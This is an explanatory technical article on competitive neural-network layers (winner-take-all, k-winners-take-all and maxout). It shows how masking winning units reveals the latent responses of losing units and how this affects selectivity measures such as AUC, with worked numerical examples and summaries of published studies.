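# Knocking out winning units to reveal the latent responses of losing units

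## Competing units and what a zero output can mean

In some layers of a neural network, the units compete. Each unit computes a value from the input, the units with the largest values pass a signal to the next layer, and the rest output zero. Researchers usually infer what a unit detects from the inputs that activate it, which doesn't work for a unit that keeps losing. They can instead measure its latent response, meaning the output it would give on an input if the units that beat it were absent. To do this, they remove the winning units, present the same input again and record the losing unit's output.

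### Units and why designers make them compete

A unit takes in a list of numbers $x$, which may be the pixels of an image or the outputs of the layer below. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$, the bias:

$$z = w \cdot x + b$$

The result $z$ is the unit's pre-activation. With weights (2, −1), a bias of 0.5 and the input (1, 0.5), $z$ is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Training adjusts the weights and the bias. If the weights become positive on the pixels that a vertical stroke covers and negative around them, $z$ is high for images with such a stroke. Researchers then call the stroke the unit's feature.

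The output is what the unit passes on, and it can differ from the pre-activation. For a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the output is $\max(z, 0)$. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (Srivastava, Masci and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a competition against a fixed value of 0. Because that value is fixed, a zero from a ReLU always means that the unit's pre-activation was not positive. A zero is harder to interpret when the unit competes against other units.

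Designers accept that trouble partly to get sparse codes, in which only a few units are active for any one input. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained networks to reconstruct images of handwritten digits from a limited number of active units. The network learned small local fragments with 100 active units and longer strokes with 40, and a simple classifier could use the longer strokes more easily.

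Competition also makes units specialise. In *Compete to Compute*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues passed the training error back only through the winners, so each input adjusted only the units that won on it. After training, similar-looking digits such as 3 and 8 shared more of their active units than 1 and 2 did. The researchers also trained networks on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9, and tested them again on 0 to 4. The error on that final test was about 6% for the competing units, 17% for ReLUs and 58% for older sigmoid units, although all three had started below 2%. The gap between the competing units and the ReLUs varied a good deal from run to run, and the researchers note that the error values depend on the training settings.

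A unit trained this way receives no corrective error signal from an input while it loses on that input. The latent response that a knock-out reveals is therefore a by-product of what the unit learned from other inputs, or from the same input earlier in training, when it still won.

### Three rules of competition

Suppose five units, A to E, have the pre-activations 5, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2.

Under the hard winner-take-all rule, a unit keeps its value only if no rival in its group, or block, has a larger one. For unit $j$ in a block of $n$ units,

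$$y_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j \ge z_i \text{ for all } i = 1, \dots, n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If two units tie for the largest value, the one with the lower index wins. The rule compares units only with each other, so if every pre-activation in a block is negative, the winner outputs a negative number, whereas ReLUs would all output zero. *Compete to Compute* notes in a footnote that a winner's value can also be exactly zero, though this rarely happens with real-valued weights.

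The $k$-winners-take-all rule lets the $k$ largest values through:

$$y_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, trace the idea to the 1980s, when each unit's output in such networks was only a yes or a no. Osaulenko and Ulianych (2021), in *Formation of Cell Assemblies with Iterative Winners-Take-All Computation and Excitation-Inhibition Balance*, still use this binary form, in which the values 1, 2, 3, 4 with $k = 2$ become 0, 0, 1, 1. They use the rule to represent the inhibitory neurons through which brain cells suppress one another. Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe a language model's internal activity with a small number of active units, now use the version that keeps the winners' values. *How a Bilingual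 LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), for example, applies this version.

The maxout rule passes on the largest value and nothing else. Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013), in *Maxout Networks*, define the output of block $i$, with $k$ units in it, as

$$h_i = \max_{j = 1, \dots, k} z_{ij}$$

Here $k$ is the size of the block, not the number of winners. A maxout block has one output, and all its units share the same outgoing connections, so a losing unit has no output of its own, not even a zero. In a winner-take-all block, each unit has its own outgoing connections, so the input to the next layer shows which unit won.

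| Rule | What the next layer receives from A, B, C, D, E |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 2 |
| Hard winner-take-all | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| $k$-winners-take-all, $k = 3$ | 5, 4, 3, 0, 0 |
| Maxout | 5 (one value for the block) |

### The two meanings of a zero

Suppose unit D's feature is in an image and D's pre-activation is 2.5. Under the rule with $k = 3$, D outputs 0 because A, B and C respond more strongly. In a second image, without the feature, A, B and C again reach 5, 4 and 3, but D's pre-activation is −1. The outputs are 5, 4, 3, 0, 0 for both images, so they don't show whether D responded less strongly than three rivals or had no feature to respond to.

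The two output lists are identical, so no analysis of them can tell the cases apart. The competition maps many sets of pre-activations onto the same outputs. The outputs give only an upper bound on D's pre-activation, which cannot have been above 3, the smallest winning value. It could have been 2.99 or −40, so the output also doesn't show whether a losing unit was close to winning. An arbitrarily small change to the input can drop one winner and admit another unit at its full value, and Xiao and colleagues built their method on this jump.

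Recording more inputs helps if the feature sometimes appears in images where the rivals are weak, because D will win on those images and its record will show the feature. But if three rivals always respond to the same feature slightly more strongly than D, D outputs zero on every image with the feature. If it also loses on all the other images, its record is the same as that of a unit with no feature. It may also look like a dead unit. Makhzani and Frey found that when they allowed very few winners from the start of training, some units never won, never received a correction and never learned anything. They avoided this by starting with many winners and gradually reducing the number.

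In an artificial network, a researcher can read D's pre-activation directly from the computer's memory. For a single layer that ranks its units once and passes the result on, this gives D's value without removing any units. The knock-out is needed to learn how later layers respond to D's signal, or when the competition unfolds over time and there is no separate pre-activation to read. Brains fall into the second case. Mysore and Kothari, in *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, describe mutual inhibition as a prominent model of how neural circuits select one option among several, and an electrode or microscope records a cell's activity after inhibition has already affected it.

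Neuroscientists have encountered this ambiguity in real neurons. Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024), in *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition*, recorded from the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers while the animals judged which side had received the stronger deflection. About 72% of the neurons showed no significant preference for either side. Some researchers have proposed that such cells respond to stimuli that the experimenters never presented. Gauld and colleagues found evidence that inhibition can also silence cells in this tissue, because the whisker stimulus recruited strong inhibition that fell mainly on the unresponsive ones. However, they activated neurons with light and did not remove the silent cells' rivals, so their result does not show what those cells would respond to without the inhibition.

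### Masking before the competition and zeroing after it

Knocking out a unit removes its influence on the rest of the network. In a competitive layer, the experimenter can do this at two points, and the results differ.

Zeroing a winning unit after the competition removes its output without changing which other units win. If the unit is masked before the competition, the winners come from the remaining units. With pre-activations 5, 4, 3, 2.5 and 2 and $k = 3$, the winners are {5, 4, 3}. Zeroing the top unit leaves {4, 3}, while masking it gives {4, 3, 2.5}, so D, the unit with pre-activation 2.5, now has an output.

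Only masking can reveal a losing unit's response. Zeroing measures how much the later layers depended on the winner, but D's output stays at 0 however many winners the experimenter zeroes. The two procedures are easy to confuse because researchers describe both as ablating or dropping a unit. Goodfellow and colleagues used zeroing when they trained their maxout networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training to keep the others from relying on them. They applied dropout after the maximum, writing that "we do not drop inputs to the max operator". When dropout switches off a maxout block, the block outputs zero and no runner-up replaces the winner.

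A mask also has to remove the winner from the ranking, which can be done by setting its pre-activation to minus infinity. Setting it to 0 would work with the five values above, but not in a hard winner-take-all block with the values 1, −1 and −2. There, the masked unit's 0 would still exceed −1 and −2, so the runner-up would stay hidden.

Masking one winner reveals D's response, but unit E, with 2, stays at zero until the experimenter masks a second rival. Raising $k$ reveals losers without removing any winners. With $k = 4$, the layer outputs {5, 4, 3, 2.5}. Makhzani and Frey similarly kept somewhat more units when using their trained networks for classification than they had during training. This gave slightly better results, which suggests that the runners-up carried usable information. Either change can give later layers a pattern that may never have occurred in training, and their response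 can be an artefact of that unfamiliar input.

### Measuring selectivity

Masking gives D an output of 2.5, but this number alone does not show which kind of zero the mask replaced. A layer with $k = 3$ fills three places on every input, even when the promoted unit's feature is absent. D would give the same 2.5 here whether it responds that way to every image or only to images that contain its feature. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter has to compare D's responses across many inputs using a measure of selectivity, which is how well a unit's response separates inputs that contain the feature from inputs that do not.

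A common choice is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, one picks a threshold and finds the share of inputs with the feature on which the response exceeds it, and the same share for inputs without the feature. Each threshold gives one point, with the first share on the vertical axis and the second on the horizontal. *Cingulate-motor circuits update rule representations for sequential choice decisions* applies the procedure to single neurons, with each observed firing rate serving in turn as the threshold. The area under the curve equals a probability that is easier to work with. Draw one input with the feature and one without, at random. Then, with $r_+$ and $r_-$ for the unit's responses to them,

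$$\text{AUC} = P(r_+ > r_-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(r_+ = r_-)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. A value near 0 also means good separation, but the unit responds less when the feature is present. *On individual neutrality and collective decision making* (2012) writes out the term for ties in full. This term is often negligible, but it is essential in competitive layers because the losing units output many zeros.

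Suppose that an experimenter shows eight images, four with D's feature and four without, and that D wins on only one of them.

| | Images with the feature | Images without the feature |
|---|---|---|
| D's pre-activation | 3.5, 2.5, 2, 1.5 | 1.8, 1, 0.5, −0.5 |
| D's output | 3.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. On the outputs, the single 3.5 beats all four zeros, and the other 12 pairs are ties that count one half each, so the AUC is (4 + 6)/16, or about 0.63. On the pre-activations, D orders every pair correctly except 1.5 against 1.8, so the AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94. If the experimenter masks enough rivals on each image that D wins on all of them, D's outputs equal its pre-activations and its measured selectivity rises from 0.63 to 0.94. If D had lost on all eight images, every pair of outputs would have been tied and the AUC before masking would have been exactly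 0.5, the same as for a unit that detects nothing.

The experimenter also has to mask rivals on the images without the feature. Masking them only where the feature is present compares 3.5, 2.5, 2 and 1.5 with four zeros, which gives a perfect AUC of 1. Any unit with positive pre-activations on the four images with the feature would get the same AUC, whether or not it is selective.

The AUC is regularly used for this kind of work. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, scores each neuron against a list of concepts and assigns it to the concept with the highest AUC. But Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, ran two simple checks on 18 such measures, and the AUC was among those that failed. One check deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which should lower the score if the measure is good. When the feature is rare, the AUC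 may barely change. If 10 images in 10,000 contain the feature and a unit detects it perfectly, deleting five of the labels leaves five mislabeled images among 9,995 negatives, and the AUC falls from 1 to about 0.9998.

A high AUC is therefore weak evidence about exactly which feature a unit detects, since a unit that detects pets in general could score nearly as well on "dog". To identify the feature, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend measures that passed both checks, including correlation and the F1 score. This weakness matters less when the experimenter compares the same unit before and after the removal, using the same images and labels.

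## A local winner-take-all block with its winners removed one at a time

A local winner-take-all network applies the hard winner-take-all rule inside many small blocks. Each block ranks a handful of units once and passes on one value, so a reader can trace the removal of the winners by hand.

Srivastava and colleagues introduced the design in *Compete to Compute*. They tested it on classifying handwritten digits without using the two-dimensional layout of the pixels. Their best network had three layers of 500 two-unit blocks and misclassified 1.28% of the test images. The units are linear, and choosing a winner is the only nonlinear step in these layers. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) still builds on this principle, although its networks learn without backpropagation.

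Each unit in a block has its own outgoing weights, so promoting a loser changes both the pattern and the size of the signal that the next layer receives. During training, the error signal travels back only through the winners.

### A block of four units

In this example, a block has four units, A, B, C and D, and C is the unit under study. C's feature is present in two of four images. Its competitors A and B respond strongly to one image with the feature and one without it, and weakly to the other two.

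| Image | Pre-activations of A, B, C, D | C's output, nothing removed | C's output, A removed | C's output, A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature, strong rivals | 3.1, 2.4, 1.9, −0.5 | 0 (A wins) | 0 (B wins) | 1.9 |
| No feature, strong rivals | 3.0, 2.2, 0.1, −0.4 | 0 (A wins) | 0 (B wins) | 0.1 |
| Feature, weak rivals | 0.4, 0.6, 2.0, 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| No feature, weak rivals | 0.5, 0.7, 0.0, 0.2 | 0 (B wins) | 0 (B wins) | 0 (D wins) |

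With nothing removed, C outputs 0, 0, 2.0 and 0. It misses one of the two images that contain its feature, and its AUC is 0.75. Removing A alone doesn't change any of C's outputs, because B wins instead on both images with strong rivals. An experimenter who stopped there might conclude that C had no latent response. When B is removed too, C outputs 1.9 where the feature is present and 0.1 where it is absent, and the AUC rises to 1.

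C's removal depth is the number of rivals that the experimenter must remove before C wins. It is 2 on both images with strong rivals and 0 on the image where C already wins. On the image with weak rivals and no feature it is 3, because A, B and D all exceed C's value of 0.0. If the experimenter removes only A and B on that image, C outputs zero because it loses to D. If the experimenter also removes D, C wins and outputs its pre-activation, which is also 0.0, so the recorded output is the same.

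With other pre-activations, masking the same two rivals on every image can distort the record of C's responses. Suppose C's pre-activation is −2 on one image and −0.1 on another, while D's is −1 on both. With A and B masked, C loses to D on the first image and outputs 0, but it wins on the second and outputs −0.1. C's recorded output is then higher on the first image, although its pre-activation is lower there. The experimenter can avoid this by masking successive winners on each image until C wins. Srivastava and colleagues used blocks of two units in all their experiments, where a single removal is always enough.

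### Why the revealed output equals the pre-activation

The value that C outputs after the removals is always its own pre-activation. To see why, let $R_j$ be the set of units that beat unit $j$ on a given input, either with a larger pre-activation or with an equal one and a lower index. Let $S$ be the set of units that the experimenter masks, with $j$ not among them. Then

$$y_j(S) = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } R_j \subseteq S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

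If $S$ contains every unit in $R_j$, no remaining unit beats $j$, so $j$ wins and outputs $z_j$. If any unit of $R_j$ remains, $j$ loses and outputs 0. The removal depth of $j$ is the number of units in $R_j$. As the experimenter masks the block from the top, C's output stays at 0 until the last unit of $R_C$ is masked, then jumps to $z_C$ in one step. Masking more rivals after that has no effect.

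C's pre-activation, $w_C \cdot x + b_C$, contains no term for A, B or D, so masking them changes the ranking but not C's value. The result also depends on the rule passing on the winner's value unaltered. Masking units in an earlier layer, however, changes the input $x$ and therefore C's pre-activation.

Some rules alter the winning value. *Task agnostic continual learning with Pairwise layer architecture* (2024) uses a $k$-winners rule that first subtracts the strongest loser's value from every unit. In this block with $k = 1$, on the image with the feature and strong rivals, A outputs 3.1 − 2.4 = 0.7. With A and B masked, C outputs 1.9 − (−0.5) = 2.4, which is more than its pre-activation of 1.9. Under such a rule, the revealed response depends partly on which rivals remain.

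Under the ordinary rule, a researcher who can read the pre-activations learns nothing more about C's selectivity from the knock-out. One ordinary run per image already gives the values 1.9, 0.1, 2.0 and 0.0, which are enough to calculate the AUC of 1. These runs also give the latent responses of all the other units in the network's first competing layer, and those of units in later layers for the input that those layers actually received. Removing winners one at a time would take several runs for each unit to produce the same numbers.

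### The effect on later layers

The knock-out does add information about how C's output affects the rest of the network. Suppose the next layer contains a block of two units, P and Q, and we ignore the biases and all other blocks. A's outgoing weights are 1.0 to P and 0.2 to Q, and C's are 0.3 to P and 1.0 to Q.

| Image with the feature and strong rivals | Value at P | Value at Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
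| Nothing removed, A outputs 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.62 | P |
| A zeroed after the competition | 0 | 0 | none with a signal |
| A and B masked, C outputs 1.9 | 0.57 | 1.9 | Q |

Masking A and B changes the winner in the next block from P to Q. This change combines the loss of A's signal with the addition of C's. The run with A zeroed separates the two effects, because it removes A's signal without making another unit win. The difference between the masked run and the zeroed run, 0.57 at P and 1.9 at Q, is C's contribution alone. A researcher could calculate this from the weights for one layer, but running the network is easier after several layers of competition, each with its own changes of winner.

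C's outgoing weights also reflect only the images on which C won, because the training update for each weight is proportional to C's output, which is zero whenever C loses. The weights 0.3 and 1.0 were learned from images on which C's rivals responded weakly, and no training step has adjusted them for images on which A responds at 3.1. A layer of 500 two-unit blocks has $2^{500}$ possible sets of winners, far more than the 60,000 training images could produce. The later layers' response may therefore be an artefact of an unfamiliar combination of winners, and checking this requires separate tests.

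### What training leaves open

The pre-activation of a losing unit is easy to read, but training places little constraint on it. If $L$ is the network's error on one input, the gradient that adjusts unit $j$'s incoming weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial y_j}\, x & \text{if } j \text{ wins} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On the image with the feature and strong rivals, C's value could be 1.9, 3.0 or −40 without changing the network's output. If it rose above A's 3.1, C would win and the error signal would start to correct it, but below that level, training on this image doesn't correct C. Srivastava and colleagues also limited the length of each unit's weight vector in most of their experiments, which caps the size of a loser's value but doesn't tie it to any feature.

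C's value on this image isn't arbitrary, however, because C uses the same weights on every image. Call the image $x_1$, and let $x_3$ be the image with the feature and weak rivals, on which C wins. If $\delta$ is the error signal at C's output on $x_3$ and $\eta$ is the size of the training step, one update changes C's value on $x_1$ by

$$\Delta z_C(x_1) = -\eta\,\delta\,(x_1 \cdot x_3 + 1)$$

The product $x_1 \cdot x_3$ measures how much the two images overlap, and the 1 comes from the bias. If both images contain the same stroke in the same place, C's value on $x_1$ moves in the same direction as its value on $x_3$. This is the main reason to expect that a latent response reflects what the unit detects. But a shared background has the same effect, and training on $x_1$ cannot correct the resulting error while C loses on that image.

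A loser can start winning without any change in its own weights. If training lowers A to 1.7 and B to 1.8 on $x_1$, C wins with its old value of 1.9, and from then on $x_1$ trains C too. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that this lets a network use more of its units than one built from ReLUs. Such switches seem to happen mostly early in training. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* reports how often units switched between active and inactive on the same image from one pass through the data to the next. In the run shown, units switched state for up to 20% of the images at first, but for fewer than 5% after about three passes. By the end of training, a typical loser has probably gone a long time without a correction from the images on which it loses.

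Some units may never win. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, started all biases in their competing blocks at zero, because random biases can let one unit win so often that others become dead. Masking the other units in a dead unit's block would still produce an output, but that output would come from the dead unit's random starting weights, so any selectivity would be accidental.

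Srivastava and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about the quality of losers' values. They used maxout networks to classify small colour photographs by finding the training images with the most similar values in a late layer. With only the winning values, the error was 9.63% on a set of ten classes and 37.54% on a set of 100. With all the pre-activations, losers included, it was 10.11% and 41.37%. The full list includes all the winning values, so adding the losers' values made the comparison slightly worse. This fits the idea that training shapes the losers' values poorly, although longer lists can make this kind of comparison less reliable in any case.

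### Forgetting and the weights of losing units

If a unit gets no correction when it loses, training on new data should leave it unchanged as long as it loses on that data. *Compete to Compute* reports a relevant forgetting experiment, in which the competing units had the lowest error on the digits 0 to 4 after training on 5 to 9.

Srivastava and colleagues saved the output layer's weights after training on the first set of digits, trained a new output layer on the second set, and restored the saved weights for the test. The test errors therefore show how well the layers below retained what they had learned from the first set. Their explanation is that units for features found in only one set change little during training on the other, while units for features common to both can be reused.

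The explanation fits the fact that losing units get zero gradient. A unit that wins on some images of 0 to 4 but loses on every image of 5 to 9 gets no error signal from the second set. However, the test measured the network's answers on 0 to 4, which depend on the units that win there. It doesn't show whether the losing unit's values on 5 to 9 correspond to anything in those images.

The experiment also doesn't show where the remaining errors come from. Training on 5 to 9 may have raised a competing unit's response above that of an unchanged unit on images of 0 to 4. The unchanged unit's response would then still be there as a latent response, and masking the competing unit, which Srivastava and colleagues did not try, would bring it back.

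Later studies cast doubt on the claim that the design prevents forgetting in general. Goodfellow and colleagues compared four kinds of unit, each with and without dropout, on three pairs of tasks, with 25 random settings for every combination. When both tasks were to judge the sentiment of product reviews, local winner-take-all units without dropout did worst of the eight combinations. They rejected the general claim and criticised the original experiment for using a single pair of tasks and one choice of settings. They also wrote that it had trained only one network of each kind, but the published paper on that experiment reports ten random starts. *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also found that these units performed about as well as ReLUs.

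Pfülb, Gepperth and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic forgetting*, trained networks on five digits, retrained them on the other five and tested them on all ten. An accuracy of about 0.5 means a network has completely forgotten the first five. When the researchers chose the best settings using both sets, local winner-take-all networks beat plain ReLU networks on seven of eight ways of splitting the digits, with accuracies between 0.62 and 0.73. On the original split into 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, they scored 0.66 and the ReLU networks scored 0.69. When the researchers chose the settings without using the second set, accuracy fell to between 0.47 and 0.51 on every split.

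Pfülb and colleagues did not restore the old output layer before the test. Retraining on five new digits can train the output layer to stop predicting the old ones, even if the units below still respond to them. Their result is therefore compatible with losing units keeping their weights, but it counts against the broader claim that the whole network remembers. By contrast, *Task agnostic continual learning with Pairwise layer architecture* attributes much of the success of its simplest networks to their $k$-winners rule, so the effect of competition on forgetting probably depends on the rule and the tasks.

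### Blocks that sample their winner

In some networks, losers win occasionally without any intervention. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2018), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Deep Networks with Local Competition*, replaced the fixed rule with a random draw in which stronger units have better chances:

$$P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The drawn unit passes on its value, and the others output zero. Alexos, Panousis and Chatzis (2020), in *Local Competition and Uncertainty for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, used the same draw to make classifiers harder to fool with slightly altered images. They kept the draw random after training, so the same image can produce different winners on different runs.

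For the block of four units, the draw gives C these chances:

| Image | C's pre-activation | Chance that C wins |
|---|---|---|
| Feature, strong rivals | 1.9 | 16.5% |
| No feature, strong rivals | 0.1 | 3.6% |
| Feature, weak rivals | 2.0 | 62.6% |
| No feature, weak rivals | 0.0 | 17.0% |

On the image with the feature and strong rivals, C wins about once in six runs and then outputs 1.9, the same value that masking reveals. An experimenter can therefore observe C's latent response by repeating the input and recording the value C outputs when it wins. How often C wins is a poor guide to its selectivity, because that depends on the rivals as much as on C. C wins slightly more often on the image with weak rivals and no feature, where its value is 0.0.

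Masking still helps in such a block, but it no longer guarantees a win. When A and B are masked on the image with the feature and strong rivals, C wins 92% of the time and D wins the rest.

Random draws also change how training affects losers. A runner-up wins some draws, so it sometimes receives an error signal. These networks also learn through an approximation called Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces the all-or-nothing draw with a smooth one so that gradients can pass through it. Every unit's pre-activation affects the smooth draw, so the losers' weights receive gradients too. The training objective also includes a penalty that grows as the chances of winning within a block become less equal. Training therefore constrains latent responses more than in the original design, but the penalty pulls a loser's value towards those of its rivals, whatever the image contains.

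### How DISCOVER names competing units

*DISCOVER* (Panousis and Chatzis, 2023) uses blocks of this kind to build image classifiers whose units are easier to describe in words. It replaces the usual nonlinearity with blocks of 2 to 24 units, and some of the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 16 units per block, only 48 of the 768 units in the last such layer are active on any given image. At this block size, the smallest network had an accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary version.

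They named the units with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to score how well a phrase fits an image. They showed the network a set of images and recorded each unit's output on every one. CLIP scored the same images against a list of candidate concepts. They then named each unit after the concept whose scores across the images best matched the unit's outputs.

Panousis and Chatzis recorded the outputs after the competition, so every losing unit has an output of zero, whatever its pre-activation. They did not examine the losers' pre-activations, and they listed only the winners' concepts when they analysed a single image. They present the shorter list as an advantage, because someone inspecting a decision has 48 concepts to read instead of several hundred.

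The zeros a unit outputs when it loses can make its name too narrow. Suppose a hard block contains C and the matching score is cosine similarity, which Panousis and Chatzis give as an example. C's outputs on the four images are 0, 0, 2.0 and 0. The concept "stroke", present in both images with C's feature, scores 1, 0, 1 and 0 and matches C's outputs at 0.71. A narrower concept, "stroke on a plain background", fits only the image with weak rivals, so it scores 0, 0, 1 and 0 and matches perfectly. With C's pre-activations in place of its outputs, "stroke" matches at 0.999 and the narrower concept at 0.72. Random draws would weaken the effect, because C would sometimes win against strong rivals, but they wouldn't remove it.

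The unit names in *DISCOVER* were nevertheless slightly closer to the names of the image classes than those for the ordinary network were. Panousis and Chatzis measured this for the last competing layer, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. With CLIP's text encoder and the same matching method for both networks, the competing units scored higher in all eight comparisons, by at most 0.042. These comparisons don't test whether a unit also responds to its concept on images where it loses.

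*Sparse Transformer* (2026) similarly treats a unit's silence as a sign that its feature is absent, in a language model with a $k$-winners rule. A second language model describes a unit from the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to sort ten new texts that activate the unit from ten that don't. The sorting was correct 86.6% of the time, against 60.5% for units in an ordinary model of similar quality. But if a text contains the unit's feature and the unit is silent because it lost to other units, the test counts a correct match between the description and the text as an error.

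### Blocks in which a zero means absence

Training can sometimes make a losing unit's zero output unambiguous. Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026), in *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, studied data generated by a few hidden factors, such as an object's shape and colour, each with several possible values. The network receives a scrambled version of the factors and has to solve many classification tasks through a narrow layer of winner-take-all blocks, in which each winner outputs 1 and each loser outputs 0.

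Under certain conditions, each block provably comes to represent exactly one factor, with one unit for each of its values. The scrambling must lose no information, the network must solve every task perfectly, and the tasks must be varied enough to determine all the factors. The blocks must also match the factors in number and size, and the proof covers the case in which all factors have the same number of values. The first step of the proof is to show that the factors are a linear function of the blocks' outputs. The factors and the outputs both consist of groups with exactly one 1 each, and both run through all possible combinations, so the linear function can only rename the blocks and their units.

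In such a layer, the features that compete also exclude each other. An object cannot be both red and green, so the red unit's zero unambiguously means that the object isn't red. Training doesn't always reach this state. With five factors of five values each, three of five networks solved their tasks perfectly, and those three showed the predicted structure.

Gutheil and colleagues gave every block ten units for factors with three to nine values. Four of five networks solved the tasks perfectly, and several units often represented the same value. A unit's zero output is then ambiguous again, because its value may be present while another unit for that value has won. In the fifth network, some units represented two values each, and a reader needed a second block to tell those values apart. Gutheil and colleagues warn that larger blocks leave more room for such mixed codes.

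Removing winners would reveal less here than in the block of four units. Each unit that wins after a removal outputs 1, whether or not its feature value is present, so the masked run gives only the units' ranking. If red wins and the experimenter masks it, some other colour must win, even though the object has no other colour. The graded values exist only before the competition, so the experimenter has to read them there.

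## Maxout and max-pooling units, where all rivals share one output

A maxout block passes on only its largest pre-activation, through outgoing weights that all its units share. Removing the winner replaces its pre-activation with the runner-up's, which changes only the size of the signal that the next layer receives.

### A maxout block with three units

Suppose a block has a single input $x$ and three units:

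$$z_A = -x, \qquad z_B = 0.5x + 1.5, \qquad z_C = 2x$$

Each pre-activation is a straight line when plotted against $x$. A's line is highest when $x$ is below −1, B's between −1 and 1, and C's above 1. The block's output follows the highest line at each point. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) calls this shape the upper envelope of the lines.

| $x$ | Pre-activations of A, B, C | Output | Output with the winner masked | Margin |
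|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3, 0, −6 | 3 (A wins) | 0 (B wins) | 3 |
| 0.5 | −0.5, 1.75, 1 | 1.75 (B wins) | 1 (C wins) | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | −1.2, 2.1, 2.4 | 2.4 (C wins) | 2.1 (B wins) | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, 3 | 3 (C wins) | 2.25 (B wins) | 0.75 |

At $x = 1.2$, masking C lowers the output from 2.4 to 2.1. The drop of 0.3 is the margin, which is the winner's pre-activation minus the runner-up's. If $v$ is the block's outgoing weight to some unit in the next layer, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(2)}$ are the two largest pre-activations, masking the winner changes that unit's pre-activation by

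$$-v\,(z_{(1)} - z_{(2)})$$

Zeroing the block after the competition changes it by $-v\,z_{(1)}$. With $v = 2$, the two changes at $x = 1.2$ are −0.6 and −4.8. The −4.8 measures how much the next layer depends on the whole block, and the −0.6 measures how much it depends on C in particular.

The block outputs 3 both at $x = -3$, where A wins, and at $x = 1.5$, where C wins, so the output alone doesn't identify the winner. Other blocks with the same input may still respond differently to the two values of $x$.

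The winner's identity can still be informative if it is read inside the block. Srivastava and colleagues classified photographs by their similarity to training images, and in one test they compared only the lists of winning units, without any values. This gave an error of 11.36% on photographs from ten classes, compared with 9.94% for the network itself. With 100 classes, the errors were 43.63% and 34.49%.

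### Why the drop doesn't measure the loser's selectivity

The drop in output after masking the winner shows how replaceable the winner was, but it can mislead an experimenter about what the runner-up detects. Suppose the runner-up detects a stroke. On an image with the stroke, the winner's pre-activation is 5 and the runner-up's is 4.8. On an image without it, the values are 3 and 0.2. Masking the winner lowers the output by 0.2 on the first image and by 2.8 on the second. The runner-up responds much more strongly to the image with the stroke, yet masking the winner changes the output less on that image.

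A small drop on one image is also ambiguous, because the runner-up may detect the same stroke as the winner or may have a value near 4.8 on every image. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to read the runner-up's pre-activations on many images and calculate its AUC. Masking all of the runner-up's rivals on every image gives the same numbers, as it does in a local winner-take-all block.

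Knocking out the winner also can't show what a loser's own outgoing weights would do, because the loser's value passes through the same weights that the winner's would have. Later layers may still respond differently, but only because the loser's value is smaller.

### Units that never win

Some maxout units can't win on any input. Add a fourth unit, D, to the example, with $z_D = x + 0.5$. Its value can be rewritten as

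$$z_D = \tfrac{2}{3} z_B + \tfrac{1}{3} z_C - 0.5$$

A weighted average of two numbers is never above the larger one, so D is always at least 0.5 below the larger of B and C. Deleting D would therefore leave the block's output unchanged for every $x$. But if the experimenter masks B, D wins whenever $x$ is between −0.25 and 0.5. At $x = 0$, for example, the output falls from 1.5 to 0.5, which is D's value. D thus has a latent response even though it never affects the intact network.

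Charisopoulos and Maragos (2018), in *A Tropical Approach to Neural Networks with Piecewise Linear Activations*, proved a geometric test for which units can win. For a block with one input, each unit is plotted as a point, with its weight on the horizontal axis and its bias on the vertical axis. The units that win for some input are the corners along the top of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. A, B and C, at (−1, 0), (0.5, 1.5) and (2, 0), are all such corners. D, at (1, 0.5), is below the edge that joins B and C, so it never wins.

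Units like D become less likely as the number of inputs grows. *On the Expected Complexity of Maxout Networks* (Tseran and Montúfar, 2021) proves that in a block with $K$ units and $n$ inputs, at least $\min(K, n + 1)$ units each win for some input vector, for almost every choice of weights and biases. With one input, this guarantees only two winners. With five units and the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit as inputs, it guarantees that each unit wins for some input vector, but that vector may look nothing like a digit.

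Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network with 2,400 units in blocks of five, and all but two units won on at least one training image. They also trained a version in which every block had an added rival with a constant value of 0. In that version, 17.6% of the units in one layer and 39.2% in the other went unused (the paper labels both figures as the second layer).

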